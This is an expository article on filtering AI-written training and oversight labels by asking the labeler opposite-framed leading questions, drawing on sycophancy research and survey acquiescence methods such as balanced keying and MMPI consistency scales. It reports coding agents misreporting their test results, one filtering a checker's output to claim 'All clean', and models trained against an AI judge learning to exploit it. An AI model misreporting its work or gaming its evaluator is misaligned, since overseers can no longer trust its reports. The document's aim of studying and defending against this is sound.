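# Using opposite-framed questions to filter unreliable AI-generated supervision labels

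## AI-generated labels and the opposite-framing check

The opposite-framing check filters labels that one AI model writes for use in training or overseeing another. It asks the labeling model the same question about the same item twice, with wording that hints at opposite answers. The label stays in the dataset if both answers express the same judgment. If they contradict each other, the label is removed or a person reviews the item. A model that merely follows the wording should contradict itself when the hint is reversed.

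A supervision label is a judgment attached to an example so that a training process or a monitoring system can learn from it. Labels include "this answer is better than that one", "this summary fails" and "this message is deceptive". People wrote the labels for early systems, typically tens of thousands per model. Language models, called AI labelers in this role, now write many of the labels because they work faster and cost less.

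### How an AI labeler makes a label

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential early procedure from Anthropic for training a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. One model wrote two responses to each of a large set of harmful prompts. A second model then saw both responses in a multiple-choice question asking which was less harmful, (A) or (B). The researchers took the probability that the second model gave to each letter and scaled the two to sum to one, so a label might be 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. These graded labels worked much better in training than labels of only 0 or 1.

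The exercise produced 182,831 comparisons about harm, which Bai and colleagues combined with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness to train a preference model. In the last step, the assistant writes responses, the preference model (a type of reward model) scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes the mathematical change as replacing the probability that a human prefers response y₁ to response y₂ given prompt x with the probability that an AI judge does. The training objective therefore includes any bias the judge has.

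The Anthropic team already had some evidence that wording mattered. They wrote 16 versions of the principle that told the labeler how to choose, drew one at random for each comparison, and found that the resulting preference model was notably more robust than one trained on a single wording. Varying the wording at random limits the influence of any one phrasing on the dataset. But the labeler sees each item with only one version, so finding out which labels depended on the phrasing requires asking about the same item in more than one wording.

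AI-generated labels take other forms too. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to mark candidate test items about false presuppositions PASS or FAIL, and kept only those that passed. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), AI judges marked statements as truthful, untruthful, ambiguous or unverifiable, and an agreement rule determined which statements went into the data for lie-detecting probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity). *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used question-answer pairs written by Claude Haiku 4.5 for the first stage of training an "observer", a monitor that answers questions in words about what an assistant did or would do.

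Some pipelines skip the reward model and use the AI's judgment as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that this works about as well as true labels where answers can be checked, but that with prolonged training the model learns to exploit the evaluator's weaknesses. A small number of true labels kept the training stable.

### When the labeler follows the question

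Sycophancy here means a model's tendency to shift its answer towards the view the user has expressed. Researchers also use the word more broadly, to include flattery and protecting a user's self-image. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured three forms of it in three small open models at every stage of training: agreeing with an opinion the user has stated, abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, and sparing the user's feelings in personal advice. The models already had at least 92 percent of their later sycophancy score before preference training, the stage that uses comparisons like those above and had usually been blamed for sycophancy. Even the raw pretrained models sided with the user's stated opinion about 72 percent of the time when offered two options. If larger models are similar, choosing a labeler from an earlier stage of training would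 not avoid the problem.

The "user" in a labeling pipeline is usually a template that an engineer wrote once, but the template can still contain a leading premise, which is wording that suggests which answer the asker expects without adding any evidence. An example is "This reply is accurate, right?" *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) studies such tag questions across 106 language models, and takes from conversation analysis the point that a tag presses the hearer to confirm. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which models were substantially more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions. A tag question is somewhere between a statement and a question.

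A labeler's slight tendency to agree can matter even in a dataset of a hundred thousand labels, because the errors it causes tend to go in the same direction. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error, which scatters labels in no particular direction, from systematic error, which repeatedly pushes them the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains how this difference affects a reward model, which fits the average of the judgments it receives. Errors that center on the right answer shrink in that average as the data grow, but a consistent bias remains, and the reward model learns it. The paper is about strain in human raters and presents the effect as a hypothesis to test. The same reasoning applies to AI labelers, perhaps more strongly, since a template biases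 the labels in the same direction on every call.

Suppose a labeler reads 1,000 replies under a template that hints each one is accurate, and the hint leads it to mark 100 inaccurate replies as accurate. Labeling another 1,000 replies would produce about 100 more mistakes of the same kind. If the template had hinted that each reply was inaccurate, the same labeler might have marked accurate replies as inaccurate instead. Two teams with the same model and data but opposite templates could therefore train assistants with opposite faults.

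*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that labels pass on a labeler's leanings. The researchers had three models rank responses under the guidance of Claude's constitution, which discourages sycophancy, and then fitted a reward model with human-readable weights. With Gemma 3 12B as the labeler, the weight on sycophancy was positive, so the labels rewarded what the instructions told the labeler to discourage. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B, so the problem was specific to the labeler. In another experiment, the researchers deliberately added gender bias to preference labels. Standard reward models passed it on to the trained model, and the bias appeared in movie recommendations although the labels had concerned only jobs. These experiments establish the second half of the worry, that a leaning in the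 labels reaches the model, but neither varied the framing of the labeling question.

### A coding assistant reports on its tests

In the running example, a coding assistant changes a program and then sends the user a message saying, among other things, that it ran the tests and they all passed. The label should indicate whether the message describes the test results accurately.

Such messages are often wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 work reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37 percent. In a separate set of cases, where a user had objected and the agent had conceded, most of the problems were overstated success, but 21 of the 339 claims misreported the outcome of a check. In one, the agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line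 showing that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, then announced "All clean", although the code still had a formatting error. An evaluator that believes such a claim bases its reward on the report instead of the work, and training on its verdicts teaches the assistant to make more claims like it.

The labeler needs both the assistant's message and the log of its actions, and it has to judge the message. In *Truthgate* (2026), a small model worked on programming tasks made impossible by a test that contradicted the others. A label built from the log alone counted nine runs as false claims of success, but in all nine the model had edited the contradictory test and said so.

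The scope of the question also matters. Yang, He and colleagues describe an agent that truthfully reported that a plugin had passed a startup test, then assured the user that the plugin should now start normally. The test had used a stand-in for the real services, and the plugin hung on the user's next try. A label about test results should still be "accurate" here, because the agent's unfounded assurance and any annoyance it caused the user fall outside that question.

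The task is hard enough that a good model makes mistakes even without pressure. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the report and the log and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60 percent of them, and about one in five of its alarms was false. But a program can verify the answers to some parts of the task. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares agents' final messages with their command logs and counts, for instance, the runs in which the agent claimed passing tests but ran none. That makes test reports a convenient place to try out a check on labels.

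The opposite-framed pair for this case is "This reply reports its test results accurately, right?" and "This reply misreports its test results, right?" Both questions come with the same reply and log, preferably in separate conversations so that the labeler's first answer cannot influence its second. Four pairs of answers are possible.

| "Reports accurately, right?" | "Misreports, right?" | Name of the outcome | Label |
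|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Consistent pair | Accurate |
| No | Yes | Consistent pair | Misreported |
| Yes | Yes | Double acceptance | None |
| No | No | Double rejection | None, or "not applicable" if the reply reports no test results |

A sycophantic labeler would be expected to accept both framings. Rejecting both can come from a tendency to find fault with whatever the asker proposes. In either case, the label depends on which question the engineer happened to write. Consistent answers rule out both patterns for that item, but the label may still be wrong because the labeler can misread the log the same way twice.

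### Two rules behind one phrase

Saying that the filter keeps a label only if the labeler "rejects the leading premise in both directions" is ambiguous. The quoted phrase has two possible meanings, which select almost opposite sets of labels in the running example.

The demand can mean that the labeler must reject whichever premise is false, regardless of which way it points. This is the reject-the-false-premise rule. If the reply does report test results, one of the two premises is true and the other is false. A labeler that follows the rule accepts the true premise and rejects the false one, which produces a consistent pair.

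It can also mean that the labeler must say no both times. This reject-both rule makes sense only when both premises are false, as can happen. For example, "reports its test results accurately" and "misreports its test results" both presuppose that the reply contains test results. If the assistant corrected a spelling mistake in a comment and never mentioned tests, the right answer to both questions is no.

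If a labeler that never errs judges 1,000 replies, 900 with test results and 100 without, it gives a consistent pair of answers on the 900 and rejects both framings on the 100. The reject-both rule then discards all 900 correct labels and keeps the 100 replies that offered nothing to judge. If the labeler instead answers no to everything, all 1,000 items pass. The rule is wrong as a general filter because it selects for disagreement. The opposite-framing check has to use the reject-the-false-premise rule and treat replies without test results as a separate category.

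### What the check has to beat

Opposite framing was in use before language models. Survey researchers use balanced keying, which mixes statements that point in opposite directions, to counter acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Work on AI judges has arrived at similar tests, sometimes by accident. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, asked Llama 2 whether movie reviews were "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". It was right on every positive review and on 15 percent of the negative ones. By swapping the labels and then the order of the options, they found that it favored the letter B, whatever B stood for. With P and N in place of A and B, it was right on 75 percent of the positive reviews and 96 percent of the negative ones. This bias toward a letter has nothing to do with pleasing anyone, but they found it in the same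 way, by reversing something that shouldn't matter and checking whether the answer changed.

The closest published work is *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which asked AI judges both "Is this response toxic?" and "Is this response non-toxic?" and counted a pair of answers as consistent when one was yes and the other was no. None of the 14 judges was fully consistent. The two questions differ by a negation and lack a leading "right?", so they put less pressure on the judge to agree. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) has models say yes or no to a user's stance, with two stances for each item. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) compares answers to positively and negatively framed patient questions, using another model to judge whether each pair of answers points the same way on the medical evidence. All three papers use paired questions to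 measure models, and none uses them to decide which labels a second model should learn from.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) includes a human researcher's proposal to filter training data in order to make a small model more honest. The method takes about 1,000 short science questions, asks each in two or three neutral phrasings, samples about five answers per question, and keeps a fact only if nearly all the answers agree with each other and with the reference answer. This closely resembles the opposite-framing check, except that the phrasings don't favor opposite answers and the method relies on reference answers. Oversight labels usually have no reference answers, which is why a check is needed.

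The opposite-framing check is worth using if it raises the share of correct labels among those kept, and ultimately improves the behavior of a model trained on them, by enough to justify a second call for every item and the loss of every label that fails. The lost labels may mostly be for the hard cases that oversight most needs. Comparing the check with a single neutral question would be unfair, because the single question uses half the computation. A fairer baseline asks the question in two neutral wordings and keeps the labels on which the answers agree. No published experiment appears to have trained a model on labels filtered by leading questions in opposite directions, so for now the case for the check has to rest on survey research, measurements of how models respond to framing, and tests of related filters.

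## What survey research found about agreement bias and balanced questions

Survey researchers dealt with acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, decades before anyone used language models to label data. Surveys often measure attitudes by asking whether respondents agree with a statement, which leaves the answers open to this bias. One way to detect it is to add a second statement that means the opposite of the first. If people answered only according to their opinions, everyone who agreed with one statement would disagree with the other.

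### Experiments with opposite statements

The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested for agreement bias in national samples of Americans in the 1970s. They randomly gave each respondent one of two versions of a question, a method called a split ballot, so any difference between the groups beyond sampling error must come from the wording. Kalton and Schuman, in *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (1982), describe an experiment about crime. One group judged the statement "Individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness", and the other judged the same sentence with individuals and social conditions swapped. In the first group, 59.6 percent agreed. If the wording had no effect, about the same share of the second group should have disagreed, but only 43.2 percent did. A pollster could therefore have reported that either a majority or a minority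 of Americans blamed individuals, depending on the version used.

If everyone had judged both opposite-framed statements, the gap of 16.4 points would equal the share of people who accept both minus the share who reject both, leaving aside people without an opinion. The people who agree with the first statement are those who consistently blame individuals, plus those who accept both statements. The people who disagree with the second are the same consistent group, plus those who reject both. Subtracting the second total from the first cancels out the consistent group. For example, if 5 percent of people would have rejected both crime statements, then 21.4 percent would have accepted both. If the two shares were equal, the gap would be zero even if many people contradicted themselves.

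*Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) compares an agree-disagree statement with a question that lists the possible answers. Each version went to about 700 respondents in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Asked whether most men are better suited emotionally for politics than most women, 47.0 percent agreed in 1974 and 37.7 percent in 1982. Asked to choose between men being better suited, women being better suited and both being equally suited, 33.1 percent chose men in 1974 and 24.4 percent in 1982. Support for the view that men are better suited fell by about nine points over the eight years, less than the 13 or 14 point difference between the two versions. Agreement bias may not explain that whole difference, because the list reminded people that they could answer "equally suited".

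The effect was also larger among people with less education. In 1982, among people who had not finished high school, 54.5 percent agreed with the statement and 32.7 percent chose men from the list. Among those with some education beyond high school, the figures were 24.3 and 19.9 percent. A researcher who used only the agree-disagree form would have found a much stronger link between education and this attitude than one who used the list. Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, had already warned that different forms of essentially the same question could lead to different conclusions about education. They also found that combining several items into an index did not adequately solve the problem.

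The survey psychologist Jon Krosnick, whose reviews of the field cover more than a hundred studies, puts the average effect of acquiescence at about 10 percent, though it varies widely between questions. Between 2017 and 2021, political scientists put 53 questions about rumors, conspiracy theories and political facts to thousands of people in the United States and China, giving each person either the original wording or its reverse. On all but one question, more people endorsed the claim when they could do so by agreeing with it than when they had to disagree with its reverse. For example, 64 percent agreed that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new Clinton emails in October 2016, which was true, but only 22 percent disagreed with the statement that he hadn't. Similarly, 24 percent agreed that regular citizens sometimes need to be a little violent to get votes counted correctly, while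 12 percent disagreed with the opposite claim.

Reversing a sentence can change more than its direction, so the researchers separately analyzed 35 questions with unambiguous reversals, most of which only added or removed "not". The bias averaged 8.9 points on these questions and 7.3 on the rest, so sloppy reversals were not causing it.

Acquiescence distorts estimates of rare beliefs most, because a few people who agree automatically can outnumber those who hold the belief. The same arithmetic applies to labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 coding replies misreport their test results, and a labeler asked "This reply misreports its test results, right?" correctly says yes to those 50 and wrongly says yes to another 50. Its error rate is only 5 percent, but half of the replies it flags report their results accurately.

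### Why people agree

One explanation for agreement bias is deference. Lenski and Leggett argued in 1960 that respondents of low social status would feel obliged to go along with middle-class interviewers. They asked a cross-section of Detroit residents about two contradictory statements, placed far apart in the interview: that it was hardly fair to bring children into the world given how the future looked, and that children born today had a wonderful future. Nearly 8 percent agreed with both. Several later studies failed to find more acquiescence among people of lower status, which weakens this explanation, though politeness may still be part of the cause.

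Krosnick favors an explanation based on effort. To answer a question carefully, a person has to understand it, search memory for relevant information, form a judgment and match that judgment to the available options. A respondent who cuts the search short may look only for reasons why the statement could be true, find one and agree. An even less motivated respondent may skip the search and the judgment and agree because it is conventionally polite. Schmitt and Stults (1985), in *Factors Defined by Negatively Keyed Items*, cite a 1967 experiment consistent with this explanation. Agreement was the strongest pattern in people's answers when they had to answer personality items quickly, but only the sixth strongest when they were under less time pressure.

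For labeling, uncertainty is the most important explanation of agreement bias. Messick (1966), in *The Psychology of Acquiescence*, recalls that psychologists first defined acquiescence as the tendency to agree with items that a person is "at a loss to answer", for instance because they lack the knowledge. *Psychology and Methodology of Response Styles* likewise treats such habits as stronger when respondents have less information to base an answer on. The surveys on conspiracy beliefs fit this account fairly well. Chinese respondents showed more agreement bias than Americans, perhaps because many of the rumors were about American politics and unfamiliar to them. Paying people for correct answers did not remove the bias, which is hard to explain by laziness alone but makes sense if they did not know the answers. Uncertainty explains less well why people agreed more readily with statements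 that suited their political side, since the bias then depended partly on what the statement said.

If acquiescence comes mainly from deference, the obvious remedy is to stop signaling which answer the asker wants. If it comes from uncertainty, even a neutrally worded statement can draw agreement from someone who doesn't know the answer, and contradictory answers mark the items the respondent found hard. An opposite-framing check would then measure an item's difficulty as well as the labeler's tendency to defer.

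### The case against acquiescence

Some psychologists thought their colleagues had greatly exaggerated agreement bias, including Leonard Rorer, who titled his 1965 critique "The great response-style myth". According to *ACQUIESCENT RESPONSE TENDENCY* (2005), critics such as Rorer relied mainly on the finding that different measures of acquiescence barely correlate. If some people had a general tendency to agree, those who agreed too much on one questionnaire should have done the same on the next.

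The critics also had evidence from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a true-or-false questionnaire that clinicians use to assess personality and mental disorder. Researchers rewrote its items to mean the opposite and gave people both versions. According to Schmitt and Stults, scores on the original and reversed scales correlated highly, so people had mostly responded to the content. But the correlation was only 0.20 for the F-scale, a 1950 measure of authoritarian attitudes whose items were strongly worded opinions about human nature and society.

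*Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias* concludes that response bias was a major factor on the authoritarianism scales but not on the MMPI, and attributes the difference to how the questionnaires were built. The authoritarianism scales used ambiguous items and scored them all in the same direction, so the tendency to agree affected scores more. The article, too, interprets the bias as something people do when they are uncertain. *The American Voter*, a 1960 study of US elections, found that less educated people had scored as more authoritarian in earlier research entirely because they were more likely to agree.

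Schuman and Presser took a middle position on agreement bias. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) notes that they called their chapter on it "The Acquiescence Quagmire" because the effects were much less clear-cut than they had expected. They also pointed out that a person can reasonably disagree with both Detroit statements about children, since the future might be neither wonderful nor so bleak that having children is unfair.

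Rorer's argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants to measure a person's acquiescence once and use it to correct their answers on every other questionnaire. It matters less for a filter, which can work without a general trait of yes-saying as long as the answers to some items follow the wording. The crime experiment found such answers, whatever their cause. But the dispute is a reason not to assume that a labeler's results on one kind of question hold for another.

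### How balanced keying works

Balanced keying is the standard precaution against acquiescence. Suppose a questionnaire about tidiness has two statements that describe tidy people and two that describe untidy ones, each answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A rather untidy woman fills it in, and her habit of agreeing adds one point to each of her answers. The researcher scores the untidy statements by subtracting her answers from 6, so that a high score always means tidy.

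| Statement | Answer without the habit | Answer given | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| My desk is tidy | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| I file papers promptly | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| I leave things lying around | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| I often misplace documents | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | | | 8 |

Without the habit she would have scored 2 on every statement, which also adds up to 8. With the habit, her total would have been 12 if all four statements had described tidy people. Balanced keying corrects the total, but each score is still wrong by a point, so it doesn't help a researcher who cares only about her desk. The correction can also fail at the ends of the scale. Someone even untidier, whose honest answers are 1, 1, 5 and 5, can't go above 5 on the last two. The habit changes the answers to 2, 2, 5 and 5, and after the last two are reverse-scored, the total is 6 instead of 4.

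Krosnick's objection concerns people who agree with everything. Someone who answers 5 to all four statements scores 5, 5, 1 and 1, a total of 12, which is halfway between the lowest and highest possible totals. Balanced keying moves this person from the tidy end of the scale to the middle, but nothing suggests that they are moderately tidy. The researcher still doesn't know how tidy they are, and the score no longer shows that there is a problem.

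The same objection applies to estimates for a whole population. The political scientists who studied conspiracy beliefs recommend asking a random half of the sample each version and combining the results, which amounts to averaging them when the groups are equal. For the crime question, the average is 51.4 percent who blame individuals, with a bias of 8.2 points in either direction. This method assumes that the bias is equally large under both versions. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested this assumption, and there is reason to doubt it for rare beliefs. If 50 of 1,000 people believe a rumor and another 100 don't believe it but agree with any statement, the original wording yields 150 apparent believers and the reversed wording yields 50. The average is 100, twice the true number, because it counts each of those 100 people as half a believer.

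A labeling pipeline can balance its questions similarly by using one framing for half of the items and the opposite framing for the rest. Like Anthropic's random draw among wordings, this can keep the dataset as a whole from leaning in one direction, but it doesn't remove the individual labels that followed the question's framing. If the pipeline instead asked both questions about every item and averaged the answers, a reply that the labeler called both accurate and inaccurate would get a label of 0.5. Training would then treat the reply as a borderline case, even though the labeler gave no usable judgment. The opposite-framing check addresses Krosnick's objection by leaving such a reply unlabeled, but the dataset loses that item.

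### Asking with the options named

Krosnick advises against asking people whether they agree with statements. A direct question with named answers, such as "How tidy is your desk: not at all, slightly, moderately, very or completely tidy?", gives them nothing to agree with. It also saves a step, because someone judging the statement "My desk is tidy" has to decide how tidy the desk is and then work out how much agreement that amounts to. Disagreement can also be ambiguous, since someone who rejects "My desk is fairly tidy" may have a messy desk or a spotless one.

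Tests have mostly supported this advice. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Tipping scales* describes a comparison between an agree-disagree scale and one that ran from "not at all" to "completely". On half of the positively worded items, such as "I consider myself a leader", average scores were measurably lower on the second scale. Answers to the positive items also varied more, and fewer people picked the same option repeatedly. Lower scores would be expected if some of the agreement had been automatic, but the comparison had no independent measure of who really was a leader. The political scientists tried a multiple-choice format in their own surveys and found no evidence that it was better. They were more hopeful about a two-step format from the American National Election Studies, which asks people which of two opposite statements is more likely to be true and then how confident they are.

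Researchers can also leave the statements unchanged and reverse the answer scale for half of the items, so that "agree" sometimes comes first and sometimes last. *Acquiescence Bias*, an online psychometrics text, cites a study from 2000 in which this produced more accurate and more varied answers. However, if respondents look for the word "agree" wherever it appears, researchers still can't distinguish a real opinion from automatic agreement.

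Named options bring a smaller problem, because people may favor an answer for its position in the list. Kalton and Schuman report an experiment with four simple questions read aloud, in which the option mentioned first gained around 2 percent. This effect was on the border of statistical significance and small compared with the gap in the crime experiment. The effect may not be small for a language model, since the Llama 2 judge was biased toward the letter B.

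In the running example, the direct question would be "Does this reply report its test results accurately, does it misreport them, or does it report no test results?" Most survey methodologists would probably try this before considering two leading questions. It takes one call instead of two and gives the labeler an option that fits when the reply never mentions tests.

### How the MMPI detects inconsistent answers

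The closest human precedent for the filter is a pair of consistency scales in the MMPI. The MMPI-2 version has 567 true-or-false statements. People often take it when something important depends on the result, such as child custody, a disability claim or a job, so clinicians check whether the answers can be trusted before interpreting them. *Interpretation of MMPI-2 Validity Scales* (2015), a set of training slides from the University of Minnesota Press, distinguishes people who answer without regard to the content from people who understand the statements and misrepresent themselves.

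The True Response Inconsistency scale, or TRIN, is meant to identify people who answer "true" or "false" to nearly everything. It consists of 20 pairs of statements with opposite content, such as "I usually sleep well" and "I seldom get a good night's sleep". Three of the pairs count in both directions, so there are 23 possible contradictions, 14 from answering "true" to both statements and nine from answering "false" to both. Scoring starts at 9, adds a point for every double "true" and subtracts one for every double "false". Scores therefore range from 0 for someone who marks everything false to 23 for someone who marks everything true, and someone who never contradicts themselves gets 9. The clinician then converts the result to a scale on which 50 is average and 10 points are one standard deviation. The converted score is never below 50, and a T or F after it shows whether the person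 tended to answer "true" or "false".

TRIN would miss a person who answered by flipping a coin. They would have a one in four chance of producing each contradiction, so on average they would give 3.5 double "true" answers and 2.25 double "false" ones. These nearly cancel, so the raw score would be close to 10, which looks normal. A second scale, Variable Response Inconsistency (VRIN), adds a point for every contradiction, whichever way it goes, so they don't cancel. It uses pairs with similar content as well as pairs with opposite content. High scores indicate random answers, which may come from confusion, poor reading or a refusal to cooperate.

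If either scale exceeds 80, three standard deviations above average, the clinician sets the whole profile aside. *An Evaluation of the MMPI-2 and MMPI-A True Response Inconsistency (TRIN) Scales* (2006) set out to test how well TRIN detects different degrees of yes-saying and no-saying and which cutoffs clinicians should use. The University of Minnesota Press slides treat a VRIN score under 40, which indicates unusually consistent answers, as a sign of "hypervigilance". Pearson lists both scales for the current edition, the MMPI-3, along with a newer scale for combined response inconsistency.

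Experimental evidence supports taking these checks seriously. In *Psychometric Functioning of The MMPI-A Restructured Form*, Pitta (2016) used a computer to replace growing portions of adolescents' real answers with random answers, only "true" answers, or only "false" answers. The replacements shifted the average scores and weakened their correlations with other ratings of the adolescents' behavior and problems. Pitta knew which answers were artificial and could therefore measure their effect directly, which is rarely possible when real people answer carelessly.

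The MMPI also shows the limits of a consistency check. A person who invents symptoms but answers consistently will score normally on TRIN and VRIN. To catch exaggeration, clinicians use other scales made of statements that few people endorse, even among psychiatric patients. Random or automatic answers can also produce a very high score on these scales, so clinicians check TRIN and VRIN first. According to the slides, a very high score combined with normal TRIN and VRIN scores means the person is deliberately over-reporting.

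MMPI scorers use about 20 pairs of items to judge whether a person's answers are reliable. A single contradiction does not invalidate a profile, since anyone can misread a sentence or lose their place on the answer sheet. The opposite-framing check tests each label with just one pair, so it can keep the good labels of an unreliable labeler, but each decision rests on much less evidence.

### What reversed statements cost

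Reversed statements cause errors of their own, partly because negation is hard to process. Researchscape, a survey company, cites a 1918 experiment in which people took an average of 3.4 seconds to answer a question with a negative and 1.7 seconds to answer an affirmative one. Someone who misses the "not" will give the opposite of the answer they intended. If they also answered the original statement, they would seem to agree with both statements, which looks like acquiescence, or to disagree with both, even though they had a clear opinion.

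Words that seem to be opposites may also differ in force. As Effortmark recounts, the pollster Elmo Roper asked Americans in 1940 whether the country should forbid public speeches against democracy, and 54 percent said yes. When he asked another group whether it should allow such speeches, 75 percent said no. Forbidding something and not allowing it are logically the same, but "forbid" apparently sounded harsher. Schuman and Presser found the same pattern in the 1970s, after opinion had become much more tolerant. In Roper's poll, unlike the crime experiment, more people would have rejected both proposals than accepted both, by 21 points. A researcher who attributed every contradiction to yes-saying or no-saying would misread this result, which came from the choice of words.

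Even a few careless respondents can distort a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items whose answers rise and fall together. Researchers usually interpret each group as a separate trait. In many published studies, nearly all the reversed items formed their own group, and researchers tried to explain what trait it represented. Schmitt and Stults suspected that some respondents had read the first few items, worked out what the questionnaire was about, and answered the rest the same way without noticing the reversals.

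To see how many careless respondents it would take to create an artificial trait, they simulated 400 respondents answering 30 items, based on the correlations in three real datasets. They reversed 4, 8 or 12 of the items and made between 5 and 20 percent of the respondents careless in this way. With no careless respondents, the reversed items were spread across all the groups of items. The reversed items began to cluster at 5 percent and formed a clear group in all three datasets at 10 percent. At 15 percent, every reversed item belonged to that group. The simulation shows that carelessness could create an artificial trait, but they noted that they had not shown it to be the cause in any published study.

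Schmitt and Stults advised researchers to look for people whose answers to reversed items didn't fit their other answers and to delete their data, though this can distort a sample if careless people differ from careful ones. Leaving out reversed items doesn't solve the problem. Schmitt and Stults mention a questionnaire about stress at work in which all eight items on "role conflict" described something unpleasant and all six on "role ambiguity" described something comfortable. As a result, nobody could tell whether the two scores reflected different experiences or just the difference in wording.

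### From respondents to AI labelers

The basic logic of these experiments does not depend on human psychology, so it also applies to language models. The warning about word choice applies too, because contradictions will appear for reasons unrelated to agreement bias if the two questions are not real opposites.

When the same person answers both versions of a question, the first answer may affect the second, since people remember what they said and like to appear consistent. That is a good reason to place the two statements far apart, as Lenski and Leggett did. A split ballot avoids the problem by giving each person only one version, but then nobody can tell which individuals would have contradicted themselves. An engineer can ask a language model the two questions in separate conversations, which keeps the answers independent, as in a split ballot, and still gives a result for every item.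 The engineer can also repeat exactly the same question to measure how much the answers vary by chance, which no interviewer can do without the respondent noticing.

Some causes of human error may not apply when a model answers the questions. A model that receives one item per call has no earlier items from which to guess a pattern, so it can't be careless in the way that Schmitt and Stults described. An engineer who puts fifty items into one prompt to save money loses that protection. Models also have no exact equivalent of social deference to an interviewer, although training may have given them a similar habit.

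Surveys also combine answers from many people, whereas a labeling pipeline often relies on one model. In the General Social Survey, the wording had a large effect on some respondents and hardly any on others. With a single model, the same tendency applies to every item, and no other respondents dilute it. Engineers therefore have to measure how often a particular model agrees with a statement regardless of its content, because they can't predict that rate from Krosnick's 10 percent.

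## Writing the two opposite questions

Even a careful labeler can contradict itself if the two questions aren't real opposites, as with Roper's "forbid" and "allow". The engineer therefore has to work out how the two premises relate logically before wording the questions.

### Can both premises be false?

Two premises are contradictories if exactly one of them is true, as with "this whole number is even" and "this whole number is odd." Contraries can't both be true, but they can both be false. For example, "this number is above 10" and "this number is below 10" are both false if the number is 10. With contraries, the right answer to both questions may be no, which the check would wrongly count as a failure.

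Two questions that sound like exact opposites are often only contraries, so the correct answer to both can be no. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. The study treats approval and opposition as complements, although someone who is undecided may neither approve nor oppose. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, used questions like "Is this a courts question?" and "Is this a consumer question?" about the same legal problem. They had four categories, so for an employment problem the correct answer to both questions is no.

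Some pairs are faulty because both premises can be true. If a reply gives ten test results and gets one wrong, even a perfect labeler will accept both "the reply reports some results accurately" and "the reply reports some results inaccurately." The engineer can prevent this with a rule for mixed cases, such as treating the whole report as inaccurate if any result is wrong.

With that rule, exactly one of "reports its test results accurately" and "misreports its test results" is true of any reply that mentions tests. The engineer can first remove replies that never mention tests, or add a third answer, "no test results", to both questions. If the labeler picks that answer for only one of the questions, the pair is inconsistent and fails.

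### "Not" or an opposite word

The engineer can reverse a premise by adding "not" or by using a word with the opposite meaning. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) calls the second method lexical negation because the negation is part of the word's meaning.

Readers may disagree about how much of a sentence "not" covers. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026), a paper on turning formal mathematics into readable prose, gives the example "it is not the case that n is odd and n is prime". This can mean that n isn't both odd and prime, or that n isn't odd but is prime. The paper recommends attaching the negation to the predicate ("n is not odd") where possible, and says that antonyms such as "even" and "odd" are more compact still.

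A second problem with using "not" in a question is that it can make models less accurate. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models short logic questions with known answers, such as whether someone who is probably going to a party might be there. Accuracy was 52.3 percent when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", and 33.6 percent when it used "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5 to 17.5 percent, while its share of yes answers rose from 23.5 to 84.5 percent.

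The jump in yes answers suggests that the model read the negated question as a request for agreement. "Is it not correct that she might come?" is an ordinary way of asking someone to agree that she might come, and a model that reads it that way will answer yes if it agrees. Its reasoning may be fine, but an engineer who takes the question literally will record the opposite of its judgment.

The pair with the most even accuracy began "Is it true that" (71.0 percent) and "Is it false that" (58.4 percent). The worst pair began "Does it follow that" (67.7 percent) and "Does it not follow that" (29.2 percent). The models answered with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set to its lowest level, so a labeler that reasons first may do better.

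Opposite words also cause errors. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, reworded yes/no questions with synonyms, antonyms and two strengths of agreement-seeking expression. Many models answered yes more often when the question sought agreement, and they were particularly vulnerable to antonyms. This is compatible with Hasan and colleagues' results, which showed only that "not" was usually worse than an opposite word.

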